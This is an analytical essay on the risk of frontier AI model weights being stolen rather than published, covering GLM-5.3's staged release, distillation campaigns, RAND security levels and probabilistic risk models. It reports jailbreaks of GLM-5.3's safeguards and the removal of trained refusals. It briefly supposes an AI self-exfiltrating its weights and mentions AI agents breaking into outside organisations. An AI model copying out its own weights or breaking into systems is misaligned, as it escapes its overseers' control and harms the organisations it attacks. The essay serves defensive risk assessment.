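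All these measures try to reduce access, whereas hardening likely targets reduces the harm a holder can do, whoever the holder is and however the copy got out. In computer security, defenders can use a strong model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected defenders rather than the public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic publication, reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But the head start can be short. According to the same publication, Mythos Preview was announced only five months before the publication's own tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with comparable skills. Somebody also has to write a fix for each flaw, and every affected organisation, such as a hospital, remains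 exposed until it installs that fix.

Defenders can benefit from open weights too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, because American closed models refused to analyse the attacker's code. The Next Web reports that the model reviewed more than 17,000 actions. Restricting access to a published model therefore takes a tool away from some defenders, and those who obey a takedown or a licence will tend to lose it before attackers do.

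### A secret copy and a public one

A stolen copy that one group keeps to itself is easier to contain than a published model, at least at first. Few people can use it, and the group may want to keep its advantage. If investigators identify the group early, police can seize its machines and a government can threaten sanctions. These measures would not help against a model that has been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times.

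Those advantages depend on somebody noticing the theft. When weights are published, defenders know when it happened and which model to prepare for, but a theft may go unnoticed for months while the thief uses the model. Even after discovering the theft, the developer may be unsure which files were taken. If the thief is a foreign intelligence service, the authorities can't seize its machines. A thief who promises to delete the file, perhaps for a ransom, can't prove that no copies remain, because copying a file leaves no trace in it.

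A secret copy may also become public later, and the risk rises with the number of people who have access to it. Suppose each of them has a 2% chance of leaking the file each year, independently of the others. With ten people, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18% a year, and with a thousand, a leak is practically certain. The 2% is invented and real leaks aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a small, disciplined group might keep a model secret for years while Meta's larger circle of researchers kept LLaMA private for about a week.

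Containing a stolen copy delays its spread, which helps because a stolen model tends to matter less as newer ones overtake it. But the holder decides whether the copy stays secret. Someone assessing a theft should treat a single secret copy as a smaller loss than publication, since fewer people have access to it, but should also account for the continuing chance that it will be published without warning.

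### Learning before publication

Since the remedies after release are weak, a developer has good reason to find problems beforehand. In a staged release, it gives progressively larger groups access to the model before it lets anyone download the weights. It might start with a few outside testers, then add paying customers on its own service, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. At each stage it can see which attacks people try and which abilities it had missed, and it can still fix the model or cancel the release. Tse and colleagues reason that a developer can always publish a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are public.

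This works only while the developer, or somebody it can trust and check, runs the model. Tse and colleagues list "controlled download for approved users" among the intermediate options. It lets researchers examine a model closely, but LLaMA and, in effect, the Mistral model were both shared this way, and both leaked. Once recipients hold the file, the developer has for practical purposes taken the irreversible step, and may only find this out later.

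GLM-5.3 is the best-documented recent example. Z.ai presented it on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks. Z.ai said the model had become very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and had done so faster than the company expected. In the meantime, selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai conceded that it would lose control over how people changed and used the model once the weights were public, and it published them on 28 August.

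Tse and colleagues present this as a model of good practice. They say vetted partners evaluated GLM-5.3 first, wider access followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai, so this is partly the developer's account of its own conduct. The framework's only cited source for the sequence is a statement that Z.ai posted on 14 August. Some evaluations were still to come at that point, so the statement is evidence of what the company planned but can't confirm that it completed them.

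Some of the outside praise is not independent either. In a Reuters report, Baptista and Chen quoted Gabriel Wagner as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Wagner works at Concordia AI and is thanked in the framework for his feedback. He may well be right that the delay was a first, but that doesn't show that it made the release safer.

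Z.ai has said publicly that it screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and trains the model to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen. Of these protections, only the trained refusals carry over to a private copy, and they seem to have been weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that comparison. But the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks the firm set, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The model completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available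 model.

The delay could still have been useful if it gave defenders time. Z.ai reports that its models found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and it offered to scan open-source code for the people who maintain it. But two weeks is a short time to fix so many flaws and get the fixes installed. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require registration for their most capable hacking models and don't lift the requirement after a fixed period, so it can stay in place as long as the danger lasts.

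The public record doesn't make clear what Z.ai learned during those two weeks, or whether any finding could have made it cancel the release. The model card gives benchmark scores for GLM-5.3's hacking abilities, but no results from partners and no test of how the model behaves after someone has trained away its refusals. The framework tells developers to run that kind of test before publishing. It also says they should suspend a release when a model crosses a "red line", but it doesn't say whether GLM-5.3 did. A developer that wanted outsiders to trust a staged release could announce beforehand which results would stop it, let testers attack the weights as a hostile holder would, and let them publish their findings before the weights are released.

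## How do theft and publication differ, and how likely is theft?

A developer that plans to publish a model can test it first and choose the release date, and can also cancel the release. It has none of these options before a theft. A stolen copy works as well as a downloaded one, but theft and publication give different people access to the weights.

| | Theft | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the weights | The thief, and anyone the thief shares them with | Anyone who wants them |
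| What the holders intend | Something they think is worth a crime | Mostly ordinary work, though a few want to do harm |
| Whether the developer knows | Perhaps not for years | Yes, from the first minute |
| Who chose it | The thief | The developer |
| Preparation | General plans only | Tests, warnings and fixes for a known model and date |

Anyone able to break into a leading AI company can probably also remove a model's trained refusals and pay for chips, so a typical thief is more dangerous than a typical downloader. But publication can reach hundreds of thousands of people, and the danger comes from the few who would do the most harm.

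If a model's main danger is that it helps unskilled people, publication is a larger concern than theft. A small violent group with no scientists would gain much from a closed model's advice on biology, but it has almost no chance of stealing the model and would get a copy only if the developer published the weights or a thief passed them on. A foreign intelligence service may be able to steal the model, but it already employs experts, so the advice would add less to what it can do. Theft matters more for abilities that a well-equipped state could exploit, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software.

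A developer that publishes weights gains benefits such as outside research, and the public can hold it to account for the decision. After a theft, researchers and defenders still don't have the model. The developer can plan whom to call and how to work out which files an intruder took, but it can't tell hospitals in advance when a particular model will get out.

The LLaMA leak falls in between, because Meta chose to share the weights with some researchers but did not choose what happened next.

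### Why steal a model?

Banerjee's self-described hasty blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, reviews the possible motives for theft and argues that money is a weaker one than it seems. A thief who sold access to a stolen model would compete with its developer, which has more chips and lower costs. The thief could instead sell the weights to another government. Banerjee suggests that some governments might pay more than $100 million, but doubts that the weights are worth that much.

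Banerjee also thinks that a rival would learn little about building better models from the weights alone, since they reveal the network's design but not how the developer trained it. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, considers the weights more valuable. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she told senators that a thief gets the model's abilities without needing the team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it, and can then modify it or build on it. These views are compatible, because a thief can use a stolen model without knowing how to make the next one. But Banerjee concedes that an intruder who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the training secrets too.

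Misuse is a stronger motive, because a thief can strip the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons work. So is getting a model that nobody sells. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, for example, most outsiders had no legal way to use it. Banerjee considers an unreleased model that speeds up AI research especially valuable, since a country that had fallen behind could use it to catch up. An AI system with aims its developer never intended might also steal its own weights by copying them to outside machines.

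The thief's motive also affects how far a stolen copy is likely to spread. An intelligence service that wants an advantage over its rivals would lose it by sharing the file. An activist who thinks all models should be free would publish it immediately. A criminal who sells it once has an incentive to sell it again, and each buyer can resell or leak it, so a sale makes publication more likely even if nobody involved wants it. If the thief or a buyer does publish the file, the small violent group gets the model after all, and defenders don't get the warning that a planned release would give them.

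Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish a stolen model, because that would reveal the theft and damage its relations with other countries. The developer could identify the public copy by a fingerprint, such as a secret phrase it had trained the model to react to. This test doesn't help while the thief keeps the copy private, because the developer can't enter the phrase.

### Do good open models remove the motive?

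Banerjee argues that a stolen closed model adds little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the best closed ones. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), similarly lists the availability of comparable abilities elsewhere as a factor in deciding how well to protect a model. Banerjee's argument is convincing in the case of a criminal group that wants general help with hacking, because the group can download GLM-5.3 for free and stealing a slightly better model would take a lot of effort for little gain.

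A government that wants to be ahead of its rivals may still have reason to steal a model's weights when similar open models exist, since even a lead of a few months has value. An unreleased model may have no open equivalent. An attacker who wants to rehearse ways around a closed service's filters needs that service's own model, and a similar one is only a partial substitute.

Theft may also cost a state less than expected. RAND, the American research organisation that published Nevo and colleagues' study, points out that states reuse hacking tools and infrastructure they have already paid for, so each further operation costs much less than building everything from scratch. Even a modest benefit could therefore justify an attempt. Good open models thus mainly deter weaker thieves, who were already the least likely to succeed.

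A developer would still need strong defences even if there were little left to steal. Lisa Thiergart, who helps lead an industry group working on protection against top state attackers, argues in *Security* (Thiergart, 2025) that countries have more reason to sabotage each other's models as the gap between them closes. A saboteur has to get past many of the same defences as a thief.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

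A rival can gain some of a model's abilities without breaking into the developer's systems. It can use distillation, which trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs. Toner stresses that this is often legitimate. Google makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models from its larger ones this way, and academics distil commercial models for research. The dispute is about competitors who distil a model against its developer's terms of service.

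In February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that in June Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory of using almost 25,000 accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, or roughly 26 per account, which a busy human customer could also reach. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that these exchanges focused on software engineering and multi-step tasks.

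These are Anthropic's own counts, and they depend on its judgement about which accounts were distilling. The company also has interests at stake. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Anthropic was asking Congress for tighter export controls on chips and was expected to go public later in the year. The scale is plausible, since OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation by Chinese companies, but the exact figures deserve some caution.

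In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's answers to the kinds of questions the student's developers asked. Millions of answers about programming can make the student better at programming, but they teach it little about subjects the questions didn't cover. Toner says that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, mainly by supplying training data, but can't be used to steal a whole model. The developers still need chips, engineers and a reasonably good model of their own.

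The teacher's safeguards also remain in place during distillation. If Claude refuses a question about viruses, the student has no answer to learn from. But the student doesn't inherit Anthropic's filters, and its own developer decides what it should refuse. Someone could distil a model's general reasoning skill through harmless questions and later train the student on dangerous material from elsewhere.

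Distillation also gives the developer time to react. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign, which involved over 13 million exchanges, while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A thief who has copied the weights already has everything, but a developer that spots a distillation campaign can close the accounts and prevent the rest of the transfer. The developer can't take back the answers it has already given, so this partial loss is permanent.

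How much the imitators gain is unclear. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up with American ones. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* similarly says that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from other companies' models rather than Moonshot's own engineers. It also notes that Chinese companies tend to publish their weights, which would spread any copied abilities further.

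People disagree about whether distillation is theft. Nevo and colleagues include it in their list of ways to steal weights, because they also cover attempts to mimic a model. Kevin Wolf, a former American export-control official, told Osmonbekov that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model". Toner describes distillation as a breach of the developers' terms, though it might in some cases also count as taking trade secrets improperly. Risk estimates are better if they separate distillation from weight theft. Distillation seems to be common, so including it would make the theft of actual weights look far more frequent than anyone has shown it to be.

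### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Much of the discussion about protecting weights uses a scale from a study by Nevo and colleagues. They interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and staff of leading AI companies, and read published accounts of real attacks. They listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways someone might get at a model's weights, in nine groups. These include software flaws, compromised suppliers, bribery and physical break-ins. Attackers had already used the large majority of them against real organisations, though not necessarily to steal AI models.

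The researchers then defined five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most important operations of great powers, and scored how likely each class was to succeed by each route. The scores run from 1, for a chance of up to 20%, to 5, for a chance above 80%. Each class corresponds to a security level, from SL1 to SL5. The counts in the table come from adding up the published scores.

| Attacker | Rough resources | Routes with a chance above 80% | Matching level |
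|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | 0 of 38 | SL1 |
| Professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | 0 of 38 | SL2 |
| Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | 2 of 38 | SL3 |
| Ordinary operation by a leading state | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 9 of 38 | SL4 |
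| Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | 20 of 38 | SL5 |

A score above 80% doesn't mean that such an attacker would steal the weights four times out of five. The experts imagined an average technology company with only basic, SL1-type security. They also counted a route as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several obstacles remained. The scores do show why stopping a state is a different kind of task from stopping criminals. For nine of the routes, only state attackers had more than a 20% chance. (Nevo and colleagues write "eight" in one chapter and "about a dozen" in their summary, which gives an idea of how rough these numbers are.)

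Each level adds to the measures of the level below. At SL2, a company keeps weights on servers rather than on employees' own machines, and logs who accesses them. But SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, who are one of the biggest risks at that level, according to the study. SL3 adds protection against staff who turn against the company, partly by cutting the number of people with access. It also requires two independent layers of security, so that the weights are still protected if one fails. SL4 requires four such layers and SL5 eight.

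RAND said in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". The main difficulty is that a commercial model has to answer customers over the internet, while its weights would be safest on a network with no outside connection. Nevo and colleagues thought the missing technology might take around five years to develop.

The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The study is therefore a better guide to defending against criminals than against states. Nevo and colleagues also warn against using the levels as a standard. A company could install every measure on the SL4 list and still lose its weights through a badly protected spare copy.

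### How well protected are the weights now?

There is little public information about individual companies' security. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. Her group deals with the companies, so she probably knows more than most outsiders, but nobody can check the estimate. She also said that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, which would fall short of RAND's suggestions for SL2.

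In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter security for Claude Opus 4, under a standard it calls ASL-3. The measures were meant to stop attackers such as criminals and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. On RAND's scale, Anthropic was therefore claiming something near SL3, but not SL4. No outside body appears to have published an audit that places a leading developer on the scale.

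In April 2026, US Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks asked nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whether they believed they could keep their weights safe from Chinese attackers. Their letter appears in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). They also asked how many people have privileged access to the weights and whether each company would tell the government about a suspected theft. Another of their questions was about the possibility that a model might try to copy out weights itself. The senators wanted answers by 26 May.

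Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* reports that the senators asked about insiders, including how many Chinese nationals each company employs. Nevo and colleagues' experts also regarded insiders as a major risk, but nationality is a crude way to identify employees who might steal weights. Thiergart warns that many of the industry's technical staff aren't American citizens and that companies can't replace them, so shutting out non-citizens would do a lot of damage.

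The companies had reasons to answer cautiously, since a detailed account of their defences would help attackers and an admission of weakness would worry customers. They could give the details to officials in private, and Axios reports that leading AI firms have given Congress classified briefings. Officials may therefore know much more about the companies' security than the public does.

### The known cases

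Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Reuters, October 2026) that few cases of hostile actors stealing model weights have come to light, in contrast to the many reports of distillation. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, had just written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt to illegally access their weights. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

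Nevo and colleagues counted one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. These were the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, and neither is evidence that an intruder broke into a leading developer and stole its best model.

Thieves have, however, taken other valuable things from AI companies. Toner describes three cases:

- In 2023, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology.
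- In January 2026, a court found Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, guilty of taking large amounts of confidential material in 2022 and 2023, much of it about Google's AI chips.
- In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

Toner estimates that the weights of a leading model also take up several terabytes. The Mercor hackers therefore got roughly as much data out of a company's network as a weight thief would have to. Although a developer should guard its weights better than a supplier guards training data, the case suggests that size alone won't protect a model.

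The OpenAI break-in also shows how long such news can take to come out. The New York Times reported it in July 2024, more than a year after it happened.

### How little a clean record proves

Even if nobody has ever broken in and stolen a leading developer's weights, that is limited evidence that theft is unlikely, because there have been few leading developers and they haven't existed for long. For example, six companies operating for five years would make 30 developer-years.

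If a thief has the same chance *p* of succeeding against any developer in any year, the chance of *n* independent developer-years without a theft is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 10%, the chance of 30 developer-years without a theft is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. When *p* is 5%, it is about 21%, so a record without thefts would not be surprising.

If a developer's chance of theft is *p* each year, the chance of no thefts in *n* developer-years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*, which gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/*n*. If *p* were any higher, a record with no thefts would occur less than 5% of the time. For thirty developer-years without a theft, the upper bound is about 10% a year.

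An upper bound of 10% per developer per year is weak reassurance. If each of six developers had a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one would lose them is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Lowering the bound to 1% would require 300 developer-years without a theft, which would take six companies 50 years. However, the same record also fits a true rate of one in a thousand, so quoting the 10% upper bound as the likely chance of theft would misuse the calculation.

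Even the upper limit is too low if some thefts never become known. RAND notes that most long-running intrusions by sophisticated attackers last for years before discovery. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of state attacks they knew of had never become public. If only half of all thefts come to light, 30 years with no known theft are consistent with a true rate up to twice that limit.

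| How one reads 30 developer-years | Upper bound for each developer |
|---|---|
| No thefts, and the public would know of any | About 10% a year |
| No known thefts, but half never come to light | About 20% a year |
| No known thefts, but three-quarters never come to light | About 40% a year |
| No known thefts, but news takes two years to emerge, so only 18 developer-years count | About 17% a year |
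| Two thefts, if one counts the LLaMA and Mistral leaks | About 21% a year |

The shares of hidden thefts are invented, and nobody knows the real share. If it were 90%, the bound would be about 100%, and we could infer almost nothing from the clean record.

The years aren't independent either. Leading developers use some of the same software, suppliers and cloud companies, so one flaw could expose several of them at once. The same few governments also decide whether to target all of them. If those governments had not yet made AI models a priority, that alone would explain all 30 clean years, and one decision could change it.

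Attackers also change over time. The models of 2021 were hardly worth a billion-dollar operation, so the absence of thefts then is weak evidence that a model that can find thousands of software flaws is safe. Hacking is also getting easier. Thiergart mentions that in May 2025 someone used OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the software that runs much of the internet. Alper reports that by October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by their own AI agents at outside organisations. Defenders have these tools too, and developers' security has probably improved, so the risk could have risen or fallen. But the early years, with weak models and weaker attackers, still count fully towards *n*, which makes the bound tighter than it should be.

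An assessor estimating the risk of theft for next year would do better to start with the likely attackers. A developer that has actually reached SL3 can reasonably claim a low risk of theft by amateurs and ordinary criminals. But it falls short of the level RAND thinks necessary against a leading state's ordinary operations, so its safety may depend mostly on whether any state makes a serious attempt. A clean record can't show whether the developer is secure against states or just hasn't been seriously attacked by one. Much better evidence would come from outside experts trying to reach the weights with a state's methods and a realistic budget, then publishing whether they succeeded.

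## How should a risk model represent a loss that cannot be repaired?

An assessor who has estimated the chance of theft must still combine it with what the developer knows about its filters, bans and monitoring. One way is to split the risk according to whether the developer still holds the weights:

P(harm) = P(held) · P(harm | held) + P(lost) · P(harm | lost)

P is probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". "Lost" means someone outside the developer's control has a usable copy. P(held) and P(lost) add up to one. All the figures must refer to the same kind of harm and the same period, such as one year.

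Evidence about filters and monitoring bears only on P(harm | held). Suppose a company hires testers to attack its service for thousands of hours and finds that almost nobody can get help with a dangerous virus. That result doesn't help an assessor estimate P(lost), because a thief who copies the file doesn't have to get past the filters, or P(harm | lost), because the copy runs without them. Estimating P(lost) requires evidence about the company's security, and estimating P(harm | lost) requires tests in which skilled people attack the weights themselves, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss.

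Once a developer has published a model, P(lost) is one. The risk from that model is then P(harm | lost), no matter how good the filters on the developer's own service are.

### One cause for four failures

Suppose a service has an account check, an input filter, trained refusal and an output filter, and each fails to stop an attacker one time in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. Suppose also that the attacker has a 0.02 chance of having a stolen copy of the model, and that an attacker with a copy always succeeds. The attacker's overall chance of success is then 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 1, or about 0.0201, which is about 200 times as high.

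A fifth layer as good as the others would reduce the total only from 0.0201 to 0.0200. Halving the chance of theft would reduce it to 0.0101.

Engineers call it a common cause failure when a single event disables several protections that would otherwise fail separately. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a similar example about methods for making AI systems behave safely. If ten methods each failed one time in ten, independently of one another, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If they always failed together, the chance would be one in ten, and the other nine methods would add no protection to the first.

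Testers can easily miss theft as a common cause of failure. They attack the layers on the developer's service, where the layers may well fail independently, so their results would show no correlation. An assessor has to include theft as a separate event that affects all the layers at once, because adjusting each layer's failure rate separately underestimates the risk. With a 0.02 chance of theft, each layer's overall failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02, or 0.118. Multiplying four of those rates gives about 0.0002, which is a hundred times too low, because the chance that theft defeats all four layers is already 0.02.

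A nuclear accident in 1961 shows how one event can disable several safeguards. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes how an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft made two others ineffective, so only a low-voltage switch still worked to prevent an explosion. Similarly, a safeguard for an AI model helps after a theft only if it still works.

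The holders' lack of knowledge might be such a safeguard. If it kept nine in ten holders from causing harm, P(harm | lost) would be 0.1 instead of 1, and the total in the example would fall from 0.0201 to about 0.0021.

Theft looks overwhelmingly important in this example partly because an attacker is so unlikely to succeed on the service. The next table keeps the chance of loss at 0.02 and changes only the attacker's chance of success on the service.

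| Chance of success on the service | Total risk | Share of the risk that comes from lost weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 67% |
| 0.0001 | 0.020 | 99.5% |

The top row matches the *International AI Safety Report* update's rough figure for sophisticated attackers with ten attempts. Repeated attempts matter even when each is unlikely to succeed. An attacker who could make 200 independent attempts, each with a 0.0001 chance of success, would succeed about 2% of the time, which is the same as the chance of getting a copy through theft in this example. Account bans therefore matter even when the filters are good.

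A developer with weak filters may reduce the risk most by fixing them. As the filters improve, loss of the weights accounts for a growing share of the remaining risk, so a company that claims to have excellent filters has more reason to explain how it protects the weights.

### How nuclear engineers treat a bypassed barrier

A nuclear reactor stands inside a containment, a sealed structure meant to keep radioactive material in if the fuel melts. Some pipes have to pass through its wall. If a pipe carrying the reactor's cooling water breaks outside the containment, the reactor loses water. The IAEA's 2024 safety guide *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* points out that such a break can both start the accident and let radioactive material escape, which it calls containment bypass.

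Theft similarly gives the attacker both the model and a way around the filters in one event. The filters may still be working, just as the containment wall may be undamaged.

The guide says that if operators can't close off a bypass in time, the only way to prevent unacceptable consequences is to prevent the severe accident. It therefore asks designers for "practical elimination" of sequences of events that could cause an early or large radioactive release and that nobody could mitigate by reasonably practicable means. A release is early if it leaves too little time for measures outside the plant, such as evacuation, to be fully effective, and large if measures limited in time and area would not be enough.

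Designers can demonstrate practical elimination of an accident sequence in two ways. Preferably, they show that the sequence is physically impossible, without relying on operators or on equipment that has to switch itself on. If they can't do that, they must show "with a high level of confidence" that it is extremely unlikely. The IAEA says that even if they meet a probability target, designers must also analyse how the plant would behave and consider further reasonable safety measures.

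The steel vessel that holds a nuclear reactor's core is a good example because the plant's safety systems aren't designed to cope with its sudden rupture. Engineers have to choose suitable materials, make the vessel as free of defects as possible, and ensure that it can tolerate those that remain. They also have to understand how defects grow, monitor continuously for leaks during operation, and inspect the vessel throughout its life. Calculating how likely the metal is to crack can support this work but can't replace it.

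An AI developer that applied this standard to theft would have to explain which routes to the weights exist, what blocks each one, and whether a single flaw could open several. It would also have to add up the risk from all the routes, since many small risks can make a large one. Just declaring that the risk was below 1% a year would not be enough. Given how little anyone knows about theft rates, no developer today could convincingly claim practical elimination of theft by a leading state. Theft is also harder to rule out than a mechanical failure such as a crack in steel, because a thief looks for the weakest point and changes methods after a failed attempt.

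Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model is the closest thing to physical impossibility, though a capable holder may be able to put it back. The nuclear guide makes a comparable allowance for some bypass accidents. If enough radioactive material would naturally stay behind to keep the release within safe limits, the designers may not need to show that the bypass itself is practically impossible.

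Practical elimination is meant for unacceptable consequences, so it would be an excessive demand for most models, which can't do much harm even if stolen. Demanding it also makes no sense when a developer intends to publish the weights. The developer could instead try to show that severe harm after publication is extremely unlikely.

The IAEA requires emergency plans even where designers have demonstrated practical elimination. Similarly, a developer with excellent security would still need a plan for responding if its weights were stolen.

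### Adding time to the model

Unlike the held/lost formula, a simple model of change over time can show how long a failure lasts, whether it is repairable or a permanent loss.

Let *p* be the probability that protection is down at time *t*. A working safeguard fails at rate λ, so in a very short time d*t* it has a probability λ·d*t* of failing. A failed safeguard returns to work at rate μ, so its chance of repair in the same short time is μ·d*t*. The probability that protection is down therefore rises through new failures and falls through repairs:

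d*p*/d*t* = λ(1 − *p*) − μ*p*

If the safeguard works at the start, the solution is:

*p*(*t*) = λ/(λ + μ) · (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)*t*))

The exponential term soon becomes negligible, and *p* settles at λ/(λ + μ), the long-run fraction of time that protection is down. Average durations give the same result. Working periods average 1/λ and repairs average 1/μ, so the fraction is (1/μ)/(1/λ + 1/μ) = λ/(λ + μ).

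Nobody can repair a loss of the weights, so μ is zero. The same solution then becomes:

*p*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−λ*t*)

In a risk model, "lost" is an absorbing state, meaning one that a system never leaves once it has entered. The probability that the loss has happened by time *t* keeps rising towards one instead of settling at a lower level.

To find the expected time for which someone else will hold the weights during a period of length *T*, one adds up *p*(*t*) over the whole period:

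expected time = *T* − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/λ

If theft occurs at a constant rate λ and is unlikely over a period *T*, the expected time that stolen weights are exposed within that period is about λ*T*²/2. Doubling the period roughly quadruples this exposure, because a theft becomes more likely and an early one has longer to do harm. It only doubles the exposure from repairable failures.

### A worked comparison over three years

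The following numbers are invented to show how the models work. Attackers find a way past a service's filters at a rate of 12 a year while the filters are working, and the developer takes five days on average to repair them. Thieves steal the weights at a rate of 0.02 a year, and nobody ever gets the copy back.

| | Bypass of the filters | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, λ | 12 a year | 0.02 a year |
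| Repair rate, μ | 365/5 = 73 a year | 0 |
| Chance of at least one in three years | Almost 100% | 5.8% |
| Expected exposed days in three years | 155 | 32 |
| Average exposure when it happens | 5 days | About 1.5 years |

For the bypass, protection is down 12/(12 + 73), or 14.1%, of the time, which is about 155 of the 1,095 days in three years. The filters can't fail again while they are already down, so about 31 bypasses begin in that time rather than 36.

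The probability of theft is 1 − e^(−0.06), or 5.8%. The expected time that a thief has the copy during the three-year period is 3 − 0.0582/0.02, or about 0.088 years (32 days). Dividing this by the probability of theft gives an average of about 1.5 years if a theft happens. These figures leave out the time after the three years, when the thief would still have the copy.

The bypasses account for almost five times as many expected days of exposure as theft does. The 32 days expected from theft are an average over a 94% chance of no exposure and a 6% chance of an exposure that lasts a year and a half on average. That average doesn't determine whether a loss this concentrated deserves extra weight.

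The comparison also depends heavily on the length of the period. Over one year, the expected exposure is about 52 days from bypasses and less than four days from theft. Over ten years, it is about 515 days from bypasses and 342 days from theft. Exposure from theft would exceed exposure from bypasses after about 16 years, though by then the stolen model might be too old to matter.

The uncertain theft rate matters even more. At 0.001 thefts a year, the chance of theft over three years is 0.3%, and the expected exposure is less than two days. At 0.1 a year, the chance is 26% and the expected exposure is 149 days, nearly as many as for the bypasses. Thirty developer-years without a theft can't rule out either rate, so an assessor should show the result for several theft rates rather than present the 32 days as a finding.

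A constant rate is a simplification. A state might ignore a company for years, then try hard to steal its weights when it trains a model the state wants. If the rate changes, the probability of loss depends on the total of λ over the period. A rate that rises steadily from 0.01 to 0.03 over three years has the same total as a constant 0.02, so the chance of theft is again 5.8%. The expected exposure would be shorter because thefts would tend to happen later.

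### When the ranking reverses

A day with stolen weights may not do the same amount of harm as a day with a broken filter. In the worked example, theft becomes the larger risk if an exposed day after a theft does more than about 4.8 times as much harm as an exposed day during a bypass. A day after a theft could be that much more harmful because more dangerous people have access, because each of them can do more with the model, or because nobody is watching them.

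The next table multiplies these factors, again with invented numbers. One unit is the harm one dangerous user would cause in one day of a bypass if monitoring stopped nothing.

| | Dangerous users | Harm per user per day | Share monitoring doesn't stop | Exposed days | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | 10 | 1 | 50% | 155 | 775 |
| Theft, copy stays secret | 3 | 2 | 100% | 32 | 192 |
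| Theft, thief publishes at once | 50 | 2 | 100% | 32 | 3,200 |

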